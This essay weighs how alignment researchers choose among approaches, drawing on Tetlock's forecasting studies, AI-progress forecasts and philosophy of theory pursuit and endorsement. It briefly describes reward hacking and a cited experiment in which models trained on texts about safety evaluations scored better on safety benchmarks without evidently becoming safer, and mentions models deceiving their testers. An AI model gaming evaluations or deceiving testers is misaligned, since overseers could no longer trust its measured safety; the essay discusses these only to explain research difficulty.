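# Calibrated belief and committed conviction in choosing alignment research bets

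## Why advice on research bets conflicts

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also includes avoiding harmful side effects and keeping AI under human oversight and control. The concern goes back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the modern field grew out of the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would follow if people built a machine far more intelligent than themselves. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned such fears into problems that engineers could work on. One is reward hacking, in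 which a system collects its training reward without doing the job its designers intended.

A research bet is a choice to put months or years of work, or a grant, into one approach before anyone knows whether it will succeed. AI safety is a small field, with about 600 full-time workers in technical research and another 500 in non-technical work, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. Money is limited too. The Alignment Project, an international fund that UK AISI runs, received more than 800 applications in its first round and paid for 60 of them from a pot of £27 million, with grants typically between £50,000 and £1 million. Each grant is a research bet, and so is each applicant's decision to spend the next few years on the proposal.

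### The approaches on offer

Most people in the field work on iterative alignment. They train a model, look at its outputs and adjust it to give better answers, often using human ratings. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third annual survey of the field by the research group Arb, estimates that this approach has more than 500 full-time workers, mostly at AI companies. That figure is hard to reconcile with a total of 600 for the whole field, so the two counts probably define the field differently.

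Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large set of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody wrote down what the numbers do. Some researchers try to reverse-engineer the network into parts with identifiable functions. Others use sparse coding to break the network's internal activity into separate "features" that a person can name. If this works, people could check a model for hidden aims without trusting its answers.

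*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* defines scalable oversight as ensuring alignment when directly evaluating a system's outputs is impossible or impractical. In one version, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge, in the hope that true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. In another, a weaker model that people understand supervises a stronger one.

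Agent foundations is the most theoretical of the four. Its researchers want mathematical definitions of concepts such as agency, optimisation and decision, because they think nobody can safely build a very capable agent without knowing what an agent is. Arb's survey lists 10 papers and posts on agent foundations for the year, compared with 44 on sparse coding, 33 on reverse engineering and 6 on debate.

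### Why choosing among them is a bet

In most engineering, a wrong choice shows up fairly soon. In alignment, the system that matters most, an AI more capable than the people overseeing it, does not exist yet, so researchers have to test their ideas on weaker stand-ins. UK AISI cautions that methods that work on today's models "may not hold up tomorrow". People also disagree about how long the work will take. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, believes that people can build AI safely, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls for slower progress in capabilities so that work on the risks has time to keep up. The forecaster Eli Lifland is less hopeful. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he denies that a year or two would be enough to learn, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent system, even if AI speeds up the research.

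Success is also hard to recognise. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that outcomes are a poor guide, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. The paper also argues that no finite number of observations can, in general, certify how a system will behave over an open-ended range of situations. Even a good test score may come from something other than improved safety. In one experiment that Großmann cites, researchers trained models on texts describing how safety evaluations work, and the models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. A researcher who saw only the benchmark would have concluded that the models had become safer.

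These reasons don't fully support Großmann's conclusion that alignment is not the kind of problem anyone can solve once and for all. The impossibility results are worst-case results about general systems, and Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. But the weaker claim that good news about an approach is weak evidence it will work where it matters seems right, and that is enough to make choosing an approach hard. People in the field also disagree about whether alignment can ever be finished. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing group in the field, wants AI development to stop until someone solves alignment, and Großmann considers that demand an example of the mistake of thinking alignment can be solved for good.

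Advice also conflicts because research approaches rest on different guesses about how AI will develop, and these often cannot all be true. For example, inoculation prompting, a small technique within iterative alignment, involves deliberately prompting a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it does not learn misbehaviour as a general habit. The *Inoculation prompting* entry on the website of Arb's survey, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, lists what must be true for the technique to help: today's language models might grow into human-level AI, progress is generally smooth, the relevant capabilities are harder to get than alignment, and models are bad at deceiving people without practice. Someone who expects a sudden jump to AI that is skilled at deception has little reason to work on it.

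One research line in the survey starts from nearly the opposite guess, that later AI may run on a quite different kind of computing machinery, in which case current interpretability tools won't transfer. Interpretability researchers also disagree among themselves. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability*, one group has given up waiting for a complete reverse-engineering and uses lighter tools on present safety problems, which makes sense if partial understanding is enough. OpenAI, which has large bets of its own, admits in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable".

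These technical guesses rest on broader views of what AI is. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, and reject the idea that it is something like a separate species. *AI 2027* presents a rival view through a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that a middle ground is hard to find, and that people committed to one of these worldviews struggle to understand the other. If so, a researcher cannot simply average the two and pick an approach that suits the average.

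The last difficulty is time, and forecasts of AI progress have been changing faster than most research projects move. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts regularly. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, one member moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group reported almost no change, and decided that its future forecasts would assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. In November it revised its forecasts sharply. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Under the forecasters' most aggressive model, an acceleration that large had less than a 4% chance. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead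 and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human ones with no AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Others read the same METR report and changed their forecasts less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but doesn't expect this to produce superintelligence that year. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually think that getting from automated AI research to AI that beats experts at everything depends on outside factors, such as data from other fields. The METR report contains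 no evidence on that point.

Political decisions could lengthen the time available again. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. So a five-year research plan might finish with time to spare, or three years too late to be useful. Mowshowitz advises distrusting any plan that works only if time is short or only if there is plenty. This advice is sensible, and it rules out a lot of what a single person could choose to do.

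### Credence, calibration and discrimination

People express this kind of uncertainty as credences, which are the probabilities they give to claims. Credences are well calibrated when they match how often the claims turn out to be true. If a well-calibrated person makes ten forecasts and gives each a 70% chance, about seven should come true, though luck will affect the count. If the forecasts are independent, a perfectly calibrated person would get between five and nine right about 92% of the time. Ten forecasts are therefore a weak test of calibration, and few researchers make that many big research bets in a career.

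Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a forecast is useful. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of two weather forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while the other says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, because it rains on half of the days marked 50%, but only the first helps people decide whether to take an umbrella. The second lacks discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't.

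The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, picks up both qualities. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The perfect weather forecaster averages 0 and the one who always says 50% averages 0.25. As *Calibration in Context* (2026) explains, the average score splits into parts:

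score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty here is the score a person would get by always quoting the overall frequency.

Suppose the forecasts are about ten research approaches instead of rainy days, and two of the approaches will work. A cautious forecaster gives each approach 20%. She is perfectly calibrated, and her score is 0.16, all of it uncertainty. A better-informed colleague gives 50% to four approaches, including the two that work, and 0% to the other six. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his score is 0.10, and the 0.06 improvement is discrimination. The cautious forecaster's 20% is honest, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the approaches. When a researcher says her approach has a 20% chance, it is worth asking whether that is a judgement about this approach or the rate at which similar approaches succeed.

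### Two pieces of advice for one researcher

Noor, a hypothetical researcher, has spent a year trying to reverse-engineer neural networks well enough to tell when a model is lying. She gives the approach a 20% chance of working.

A friend who forecasts as a hobby tells a researcher to hedge her bet on reverse-engineering neural networks. He says an 80% chance of failure is a good reason to keep two or three projects going, look at the evidence every month and leave a project when its chance of success drops. The best forecasters in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies did tend to draw on many ideas and revise often. Her old supervisor tells her to commit fully to the one project, because reverse-engineering a neural network can't be done part-time and many scientific breakthroughs came from people who stuck to one approach for years while the evidence of the day was against them. But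 people remember the stubborn scientists who turned out to be right much better than those who turned out to be wrong, and alignment has only a short record of kept and abandoned approaches.

The advice conflicts partly because Noor's 20% depends on how much she works on the approach, which the figure doesn't show. Say she thinks there is a 50% chance that the approach can work at all and, if it can, a 40% chance that she gets it working in time by working on it full-time. Together that makes 20%. If she follows her friend's advice and halves her hours, and the 40% falls to 10%, the total drops to 5% even though her opinion of the idea hasn't changed. "Hedge" can mean keeping her probabilities modest or splitting her time, and reasons for one are not automatically reasons for the other, so she could work on the approach full-time and still put its chance of success at 20%.

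So Noor's friend and her supervisor are partly answering different questions. What Noor should believe depends on the evidence, not on how much she wants the approach to succeed. Some people think a researcher needs an inflated credence to keep going through bad years. That may be true about motivation, but it wouldn't make the inflated credence accurate.

What a researcher should work on depends on how likely she thinks each approach is to succeed, but also on the value of success, her skills, what she would learn from failing, the time left, and how many people already work on it. Suppose a popular rival approach has a 40% chance of success, and her joining its hundred researchers would raise that by 0.1 percentage points, while her own approach has a 15% chance without her and a 20% chance with her. If the two successes would be worth about the same, she does far more good by working on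 her own approach, even though she thinks it is less likely to work.

A funder with sixty grants can hedge in a way that Noor can't, by backing many people who each commit to one thing. If five approaches each have a 20% chance of working and are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one works. But if all five need today's language models to develop smoothly into the systems that matter, they will tend to fail together, and the 67% can drop most of the way back to 20%, even if all five researchers work hard and are honest about the odds. OpenAI gives a similar reason for funding "uncorrelated" work outside the big companies, which would still matter if today's dominant methods fail to scale.

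## Calibrated belief and the forecasting evidence for it

Noor's friend bases his advice on research that Philip Tetlock began in the 1980s. Tetlock had watched political advisers on the left and the right misjudge the last years of the Soviet Union and then explain their mistakes away, so he decided to score experts' forecasts. He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. By 2003 they had made 82,361 forecasts, according to *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007). A summary of Tetlock's talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007) gives the number as 28,000. The first figure is about three times the second, probably because each question called for three probabilities.

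A typical question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among them. As Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and discrimination, the two qualities that the Brier score combines. He compared the experts with Berkeley undergraduates, simple statistical rules, and an imaginary chimpanzee that assigns each outcome a one-third probability.

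Experts' style of thinking made a significant difference to their accuracy, but their education, years of experience and access to classified information did not. Tetlock took the labels "fox" and "hedgehog" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had revived an old Greek line that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Experts placed themselves on the scale by agreeing or disagreeing with 13 statements, which the blog post *Quiz* reproduces with their weights. In the most heavily weighted item, they classified themselves as foxes or hedgehogs. Another item was that people more often abandon good ideas too quickly than stick with bad ones too long. Noor's supervisor would agree with that, and agreeing moved an expert towards the hedgehog end. A belief in persistence is therefore only one part of the hedgehog style on this scale, and the results can't show whether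 it does any harm on its own.

A second post, *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, gives the scores from Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. Higher scores are better, and the average expert scores zero.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Best statistical models | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's recent trend | 0.035 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
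| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |

Foxes consistently outperformed hedgehogs, but they still lost to a rule that extends the recent trend. Hedgehogs also did worse inside their own specialty than outside it, while foxes did better inside theirs. LeCompte notes in a summary of *Expert Political Judgment* that hedgehogs were especially weak at long-range forecasts in their own field. One explanation is that people who know more can find more ways to defend a favourite theory.

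The experts' reactions to results point the same way. When a forecast failed, foxes moved their beliefs about 59% as far as probability theory required, and hedgehogs 19%. When a forecast succeeded, foxes moved 60% of the way and hedgehogs 80%. So foxes under-reacted about equally to successes and failures, while hedgehogs updated much more on successes. Anyone who updates as the hedgehogs did for a few years will become very sure of a theory, whatever its record.

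"Long-range" here meant five years at most. Tetlock asked some of the experts a few longer-range questions in 1988 and 1997, and could score the last of them only in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Over periods of up to 25 years, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. They warn that the samples were small, that the forecasters were rushed, and that they lacked the main study's measures of thinking style. They also reject the popular summary of the earlier book, that it showed experts do no better than a chimp throwing darts.

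### What hedgehogs get right

Tetlock himself made a case for hedgehogs in a talk, noting that some of them foresaw the civil war in Yugoslavia, Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. Hedgehogs also predicted a global depression and a Dow Jones index of 36,000, neither of which had happened by the time of the talk. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner accept that hedgehogs make a disproportionate share of the spectacular correct calls, and that it is a value judgement whether those calls justify the false alarms.

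The Brier score is the average squared error of a set of forecasts, so lower is better. Suppose two forecasters each estimate the chances of ten political shocks this year, and one happens. A cautious forecaster gives every shock 10%. She is off by 0.1 nine times and by 0.9 once, so her score is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09. A bold forecaster gives 90% to four shocks, including the one that happens, and 0% to the other six. His score is (0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.244, much worse than hers, although only he called the event.

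He would have narrowly won, with a score of 0.082, if he had raised one false alarm instead of three. He would also have won with the same four picks at 25% each, which scores 0.075. He was good at picking candidates, but he lost because he gave each pick 90%.

Now suppose the ten questions are about research approaches, each costing £1 million to fund, and the one that works is worth £20 million. The cautious forecaster gives each approach a 10% chance, which makes them all look worth funding, so she funds all ten and comes out £10 million ahead. The bold forecaster funds four, including the one that works, and comes out £16 million ahead. The Brier score weights every question equally, regardless of what a hit is worth, so a forecaster with a worse score can be a better guide to spending.

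This example does little to defend real hedgehogs, because their picks were worse too. Foxes beat them on discrimination as well as calibration. Tetlock tried giving extra credit for bold correct calls, adjusting for hard questions and giving partial credit for near misses, but only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap.

Averaging helped hedgehogs more than foxes. The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', and beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors tended to cancel out. Tschoegl, who once forecast the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, found that his clients consulted several forecasters to learn how far apart sensible opinions could be. Optimistic and pessimistic hedgehogs were useful for that only if they didn't drift towards the consensus.

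The economist John Cochrane offered a different defence, that hedgehogs understand causes and so do best at conditional forecasts, such as "if the government does this, that will follow". Gardner and Tetlock doubt it, partly because such claims are hard to check. The government rarely does exactly what the forecaster had in mind, so he can always blame the difference if his forecast fails. This is a good reply about politics but a weaker one about laboratory work. If Noor predicts that changing a model in a certain way will remove a behaviour, she can make the change and check. She can't do this for the AI systems she cares about most, because nobody has built them yet.

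### Later tournaments and the best forecasters

In 2011 the research arm of the US intelligence agencies began a much larger contest. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) describes Gardner and Tetlock's plan for it, in which five teams would compete and Tetlock's would sort 2,400 volunteers by thinking style and test ways of combining their forecasts. The blogger Kadavy writes that the tournaments gathered more than a million forecasts and that Tetlock's team won. Tetlock called the most accurate volunteers "superforecasters", and people now use the word for anyone with a similar record.

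Skilled forecasters update more often than other people and by smaller amounts. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) notes that they also use finer gradations, choosing 37% where most people would round to 40%. They also consider how long a period the question covers. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% a year and the years are independent, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. People who don't do this calculation tend to add the yearly chances up to 100%, or to leave the answer near 1%.

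Even very good forecasters are sometimes badly wrong. The same paper reports results for ten professionals hired by the forecasting site Metaculus, who answered 157 questions. Their median Brier score was 0.0225, roughly the score for putting 85% on the correct answer, but their mean was 0.157 because they did very badly on a minority of questions.

It is less clear how far the skill carries over to other kinds of questions. In Tetlock's original study, people who did well on short-range questions also did well on longer-range ones and outside their own field. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) cautions that superforecasters in one domain aren't necessarily superforecasters in another, and they struggled with forecasts about AI.

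### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and to try to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Among them were four AI benchmarks: scores on three tests, and the year in which an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what then happened:

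| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress, and superforecasters were further off. One wrong belief about that speed would produce all four errors, so they are not really separate failures. Both groups also expected too much of climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. The typical member of either group did not beat simple rules that assume no change or continue the current trend, though the rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

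The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had seen a similar pattern in contests he ran between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the researchers' calibration had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a test on which models did worse than forecasters expected.

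Superforecasters have since moved towards the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares a panel's answers from spring 2026 with those from nine months earlier. The panel rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Experts went from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89, almost where the experts had started. The fox style is supposed to make forecasters willing to revise their views. The superforecasters did revise theirs, but they took most of a year to reach a view that people closer to the subject already held.

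This is evidence that knowing the field helps, but not that being a hedgehog does, because AI researchers can be foxes and nobody in the tournament sorted the experts by thinking style.

### From forecasting well to choosing research

Advice to "think like a fox" often becomes advice to distrust theories, an attitude Eliezer Yudkowsky calls blind empiricism. He recalls asking to see the design of an AI experiment before its result, so that he could predict the outcome. A technically trained supporter of his research institute seemed to think he wanted to predict *instead of* experimenting. Yudkowsky thinks theories make experiments informative. If someone has used a theory to predict the result, a surprise counts against the theory, and neither side can reinterpret the result afterwards. He also wants practice at predicting, because with a sufficiently capable AI the first failed experiment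 might be fatal.

In another conversation, a start-up founder had concluded that users didn't want a product because they were indifferent to a crude version of it. Yudkowsky had predicted the indifference, because the crude version wasn't the best available tool for anything the users wanted to do. He thought the founder had learned almost nothing, since the test could hardly have come out differently.

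His other argument is about the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar cases turned out and ignoring the details of this one. The inside view starts from those details and a model of how they produce a result. Yudkowsky agrees that the outside view works better when there are plenty of similar cases. In one study he cites, students expected to finish assignments ten days early but finished one day early, as they remembered doing in the past. But the method needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a success rate. Noor could compare her project with young scientific fields, with safety engineering, or with failed attempts to understand the brain. Each comparison gives a different rate, and choosing among them requires an inside view of how neural networks work.

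Rob Bensinger, who has worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people who pride themselves on being foxes spend too long on claims that are easy to check and matter little, such as a clean trial on a side issue. He thinks they spend too little time on informal arguments that matter a lot. Checking easy claims quickly feels like progress, and nobody looks arrogant for deferring to clear data. But moving from 50% to 60% confidence on an important question can be worth more than moving from 50% to 95% on a minor one. In alignment, an easy question might be whether a method raises a benchmark score, and a harder one whether it would still work on a model trying to deceive its testers.

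People on the forecasting side can fairly reply to part of this that Tetlock's foxes did use theories, and that the best of them borrowed pieces from many hedgehogs, so someone who refuses to theorise is not following his advice. Yudkowsky also says that his defence of theory assumes the theorist will drop a theory when its predictions fail, and he allows that people who can't do this may be better off without big theories. The 19% figure suggests that many theorists can't, so a researcher who trusts her inside view should have a written record of her predictions, including the failed ones.

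Forecasters can also make some progress on the questions that Bensinger says they neglect. In one Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk looked together for the questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Tetlock and colleagues want rival schools to agree in advance on bets about questions like these, with a public record of who honours them. This works only if the important claim has some consequence that people can see soon. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's views on the long-run risks, so people can't use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-run view to trust.

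A larger difference between forecasting and research is that forecasters answer questions someone else has written, with listed outcomes that are settled within months or a few years. A researcher has to think of an approach before anyone can put a probability on it, and may never get a clear answer. The tournaments did not test this ability, so they don't show whether good forecasters have it. In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says political experts are good at asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures but bad at forecasting. If the same is true in science, the person who invents an approach may be the wrong person to ask for its odds. Good odds on ready-made questions are also becoming easier to get. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters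 on ForecastBench* puts the best AI systems about level with superforecasters on its standing set of questions.

Imagining more possibilities can make probability estimates less accurate. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then had them give a probability to each of several detailed scenarios in which it did or didn't. Their first answers added up to 100%. The scenario answers added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among foxes, who found something plausible in every story. When Tetlock made them adjust their numbers to total 100%, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. Noor invents scenarios for a living, so the 20% she wrote down before imagining all the ways her approach might work could be more accurate than a later estimate.

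## Believing, pursuing and endorsing an approach

If Noor told her supervisor about the 20%, he might say she lacked conviction. But people use "conviction" for at least five attitudes, and a low number rules out only one, a high credence that reverse-engineering neural networks will work. She could still accept that claim as a working premise and plan her experiments as though it were true. She could pursue the approach, working on it to find out what it can do. She could endorse it, defending it in talks and papers as her own position. And she could care about it and want it to succeed.

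Each attitude can occur without the others. An engineer who designs a bridge with Newton's mechanics relies on premises that he knows are not strictly true and does not wish to defend. A student can pursue her supervisor's theory for three years without endorsing it. Noor may want somebody to solve the problem, and so hope that debate works, without spending any time on it herself. Someone else may be 90% sure that a popular method will work but not pursue it because a hundred people already are.

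The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished believing a claim from accepting it. As Ward Jones explains in *Is Scientific Theory-Commitment Doxastic or Practical?*, Cohen took belief to be a disposition to feel that a claim is true, which nobody can choose to have. Accepting a claim is a policy of using it as a premise in a particular setting, whatever one feels. A lawyer can believe that her client is guilty but accept that he is innocent and argue accordingly. Cohen thought scientists would do better to accept their theories without believing them, since a believer may be slower to change her mind when a better theory comes along.

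### Reasons to pursue a theory that are not evidence for it

Philosophers of science became interested in pursuit because a new theory nearly always has less evidence behind it than the established one. Working on the new theory therefore looks irrational, yet science would stall if nobody did. In the 1970s Larry Laudan responded by separating the question of whether the evidence justifies accepting a theory from the question of whether the theory deserves more work. As Jones reads Laudan, accepting a theory meant believing that it would go on solving important problems. Laudan did not think it required believing the theory true.

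Laudan also proposed that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it has been solving problems faster than its rivals, a test that von Eckardt (1990) sets out and criticises in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*. The test fits alignment badly. Iterative alignment has more than 500 workers, so it will probably solve more problems in a year than agent foundations does, regardless of which is the better idea. The problems it solves also concern today's models.

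The philosopher Will Fleisher's *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (2022) gives a longer list of reasons for pursuit, including testability. Most testable theories are false, so testability is very weak evidence that a theory is true. But it is a strong reason to work on the theory, because people learn something from a good test whatever the result. If Noor trains a small model to lie about one topic and her tools miss it, researchers learn something about the tools.

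A fruitful analogy is another reason to pursue an approach. Physicists who pictured gas atoms as billiard balls could use what they knew about colliding balls to make predictions about gases. The best analogies start from something people understand well, map clearly onto the new subject and leave room for extension. "Reverse-engineering" a neural network is an analogy with recovering a program's design from its finished code. It suggests looking for parts with separate functions, and could do so even if neural networks turned out not to have any.

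Some facts are reasons both to pursue a theory and to doubt it. An anomaly, a fact that a theory explains badly, is evidence against the theory, but it also shows researchers where to work. Neglect is some reason to doubt a theory, because other people have probably judged it unlikely, but a newcomer can often contribute more to a neglected theory than to a crowded one.

Fleisher's main example is the discovery that bacteria cause many stomach ulcers. In 1980 nearly all doctors blamed excess acid, and treatments based on that theory worked reasonably well. A landmark study from 1954 had also suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. But Barry Marshall and Robin Warren had seen bacteria in stomach samples, and knew that the old study had not used the silver stain that makes them visible. Fleisher supposes that a reasonable person at the time would have given the bacterial theory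 about a 15% chance of being true, while almost nobody was working on it. Marshall and Warren pursued it and later won a Nobel Prize. The 15% is an idealisation, and they may have been much more confident themselves. The case therefore shows that it can be reasonable to pursue an unlikely theory, but not that the people who do so pursue it without believing it.

Fleisher's reasons all concern what helps inquiry succeed, but alignment researchers also need a working safeguard by a date nobody knows. If Noor spends four years showing that an approach fails, her result contributes to inquiry but does little for safety if companies have already built the systems she was worried about. So testability should count for more when the tests are quick.

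### What endorsement is

A researcher can pursue a theory without taking its side. Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* describes a stronger attitude, using the invented example of Ellie, an entomologist who studies the Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think the moth's bright wing colours warn predators that it is poisonous. A newer hypothesis is that the moths use the colours to signal to each other. Nobody has done the behavioural studies, and Ellie thinks the warning theory is more likely. But few people are working on the signalling hypothesis, so she takes it up. She defends it against objections and sometimes states in print that it is true, though outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

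Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude endorsement and gives it seven conditions, all of them relative to a field of research:

1. She is disposed to assert the claim, or to express commitment to it in some other way.
2. She thinks she has an obligation to defend it.
3. She uses it as a premise in further reasoning.
4. She shapes her research partly around it.
5. Her commitment is resilient, so it survives bad news.
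6. She regards the claim as a live option, meaning that she does not know it is false.
7. Her aim in endorsing it is to help inquiry go well.

In later work, Fleisher treats these features as typical, so a person can still endorse a claim even if one is missing. He also allows that someone may both believe and endorse the same claim.

Anyone who comes to think a claim is more likely false than true should stop believing it. They can still endorse it, because endorsement never required a credence above one half, and because other reasons for endorsing it, such as its being neglected and testable, may be as strong as before. Fleisher adds that counter-evidence sometimes turns out to be misleading, so a field loses something if researchers respond to the first bad result by abandoning work that takes substantial resources.

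He also builds this resilience into a formal rule. A researcher should endorse whichever theory has the highest expected value, where value depends on whether the theory is true, how informative it is and how much her own work adds to its chance of success. An "inertia" condition makes a theory much more valuable to her once she has endorsed it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ellie gives signalling a 30% chance of being true and the warning theory 70%. Endorsing signalling is worth 10 if it is true and 4 if it is false, because the tests would be useful anyway. Endorsing the crowded warning theory is worth 5 if it is true and 1 if it is false. The expected value is 5.8 for signalling and 3.8 for the warning theory, so she endorses signalling. Then a study lowers her credence in signalling to 5%. The expected values become 4.3 and 4.8, so she would switch without inertia, but she stays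 if inertia adds 2 points to signalling.

But she also stays if her credence falls to one in a thousand, where the values are about 6 and 5. Fleisher's condition adds a bonus to the value of the endorsed theory in every possible situation, including those where it is false, and he doesn't say how large the bonus is. A large enough bonus would keep a researcher on a hopeless theory until she knew it was false. Some of the bonus represents things such as the skills and equipment she has built up, which already count in how much her work adds. The rest guards against overreacting to one bad result, and a small bonus that runs out on a fixed date would do that.

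The limit on known falsehoods doesn't solve this problem in alignment. It rules out endorsing views that people know are false, and Fleisher's examples are denial of human-caused climate change and racist pseudoscience. But nobody can know that reverse-engineering will fail on systems that don't exist yet. Almost every alignment approach will stay a live option in Fleisher's sense for as long as anyone wants to work on it.

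### Objections to advocating what one doesn't believe

Many philosophers think that sincerely asserting something requires believing it, which would make Ellie insincere. Fleisher's *Endorsement and Assertion* replies that researchers make assertions for two purposes. When a biologist reports the result of a DNA test, she is adding to the shared evidence, and colleagues will take her word for it, so she needs strong grounds for what she reports. When she says that people domesticated dogs twice, she expects colleagues to debate the claim. Those who disagree have to speak up and give reasons, because otherwise the conversation will go on as if they had agreed. Fleisher's *A Defense of Endorsement* defines sincerity as not intending to deceive, and nobody at a conference is deceived if everyone there understands that researchers may assert claims they don't believe.

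The dog example is about a real researcher, Greger Larson, an evolutionary biologist at Oxford. He published the claim that dogs have a dual origin and kept defending it. When a journalist asked how confident he was, he said 7 out of 10 if he was being bold. This is good evidence that researchers assert theories they aren't sure of. It is weaker evidence that they endorse theories they think are probably false, since 70% is well above half. The clear example of that is Ellie, a character Fleisher made up.

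Elizabeth Jackson, another philosopher, finds it spineless to endorse a theory without believing it. For example, a speaker might declare at a conference that a theory is correct, then admit over drinks to being 40% confident. Fleisher answers that sticking with a theory through years of unfavourable evidence takes courage, and that someone who needed to believe the theory would have to either quit or believe against the evidence. This seems right about continuing to work on a theory, but it doesn't explain why the speaker couldn't have mentioned the 40% in the talk.

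A more serious worry is about people outside the field. Jones points out that the public believes what scientists commit themselves to, and that this would be a misuse of science if scientists didn't believe it themselves. He thinks they mostly do believe it. He argues that people can't go on believing something while thinking they believe it for reasons unrelated to its truth. So if scientists' commitments are beliefs, scientists should resist that kind of explanation of their own views, and he finds that they do. In one set of interviews, biochemists on both sides of a dispute attributed their opponents' views to strong personalities or being too invested in a theory, and their own views to the experiments.

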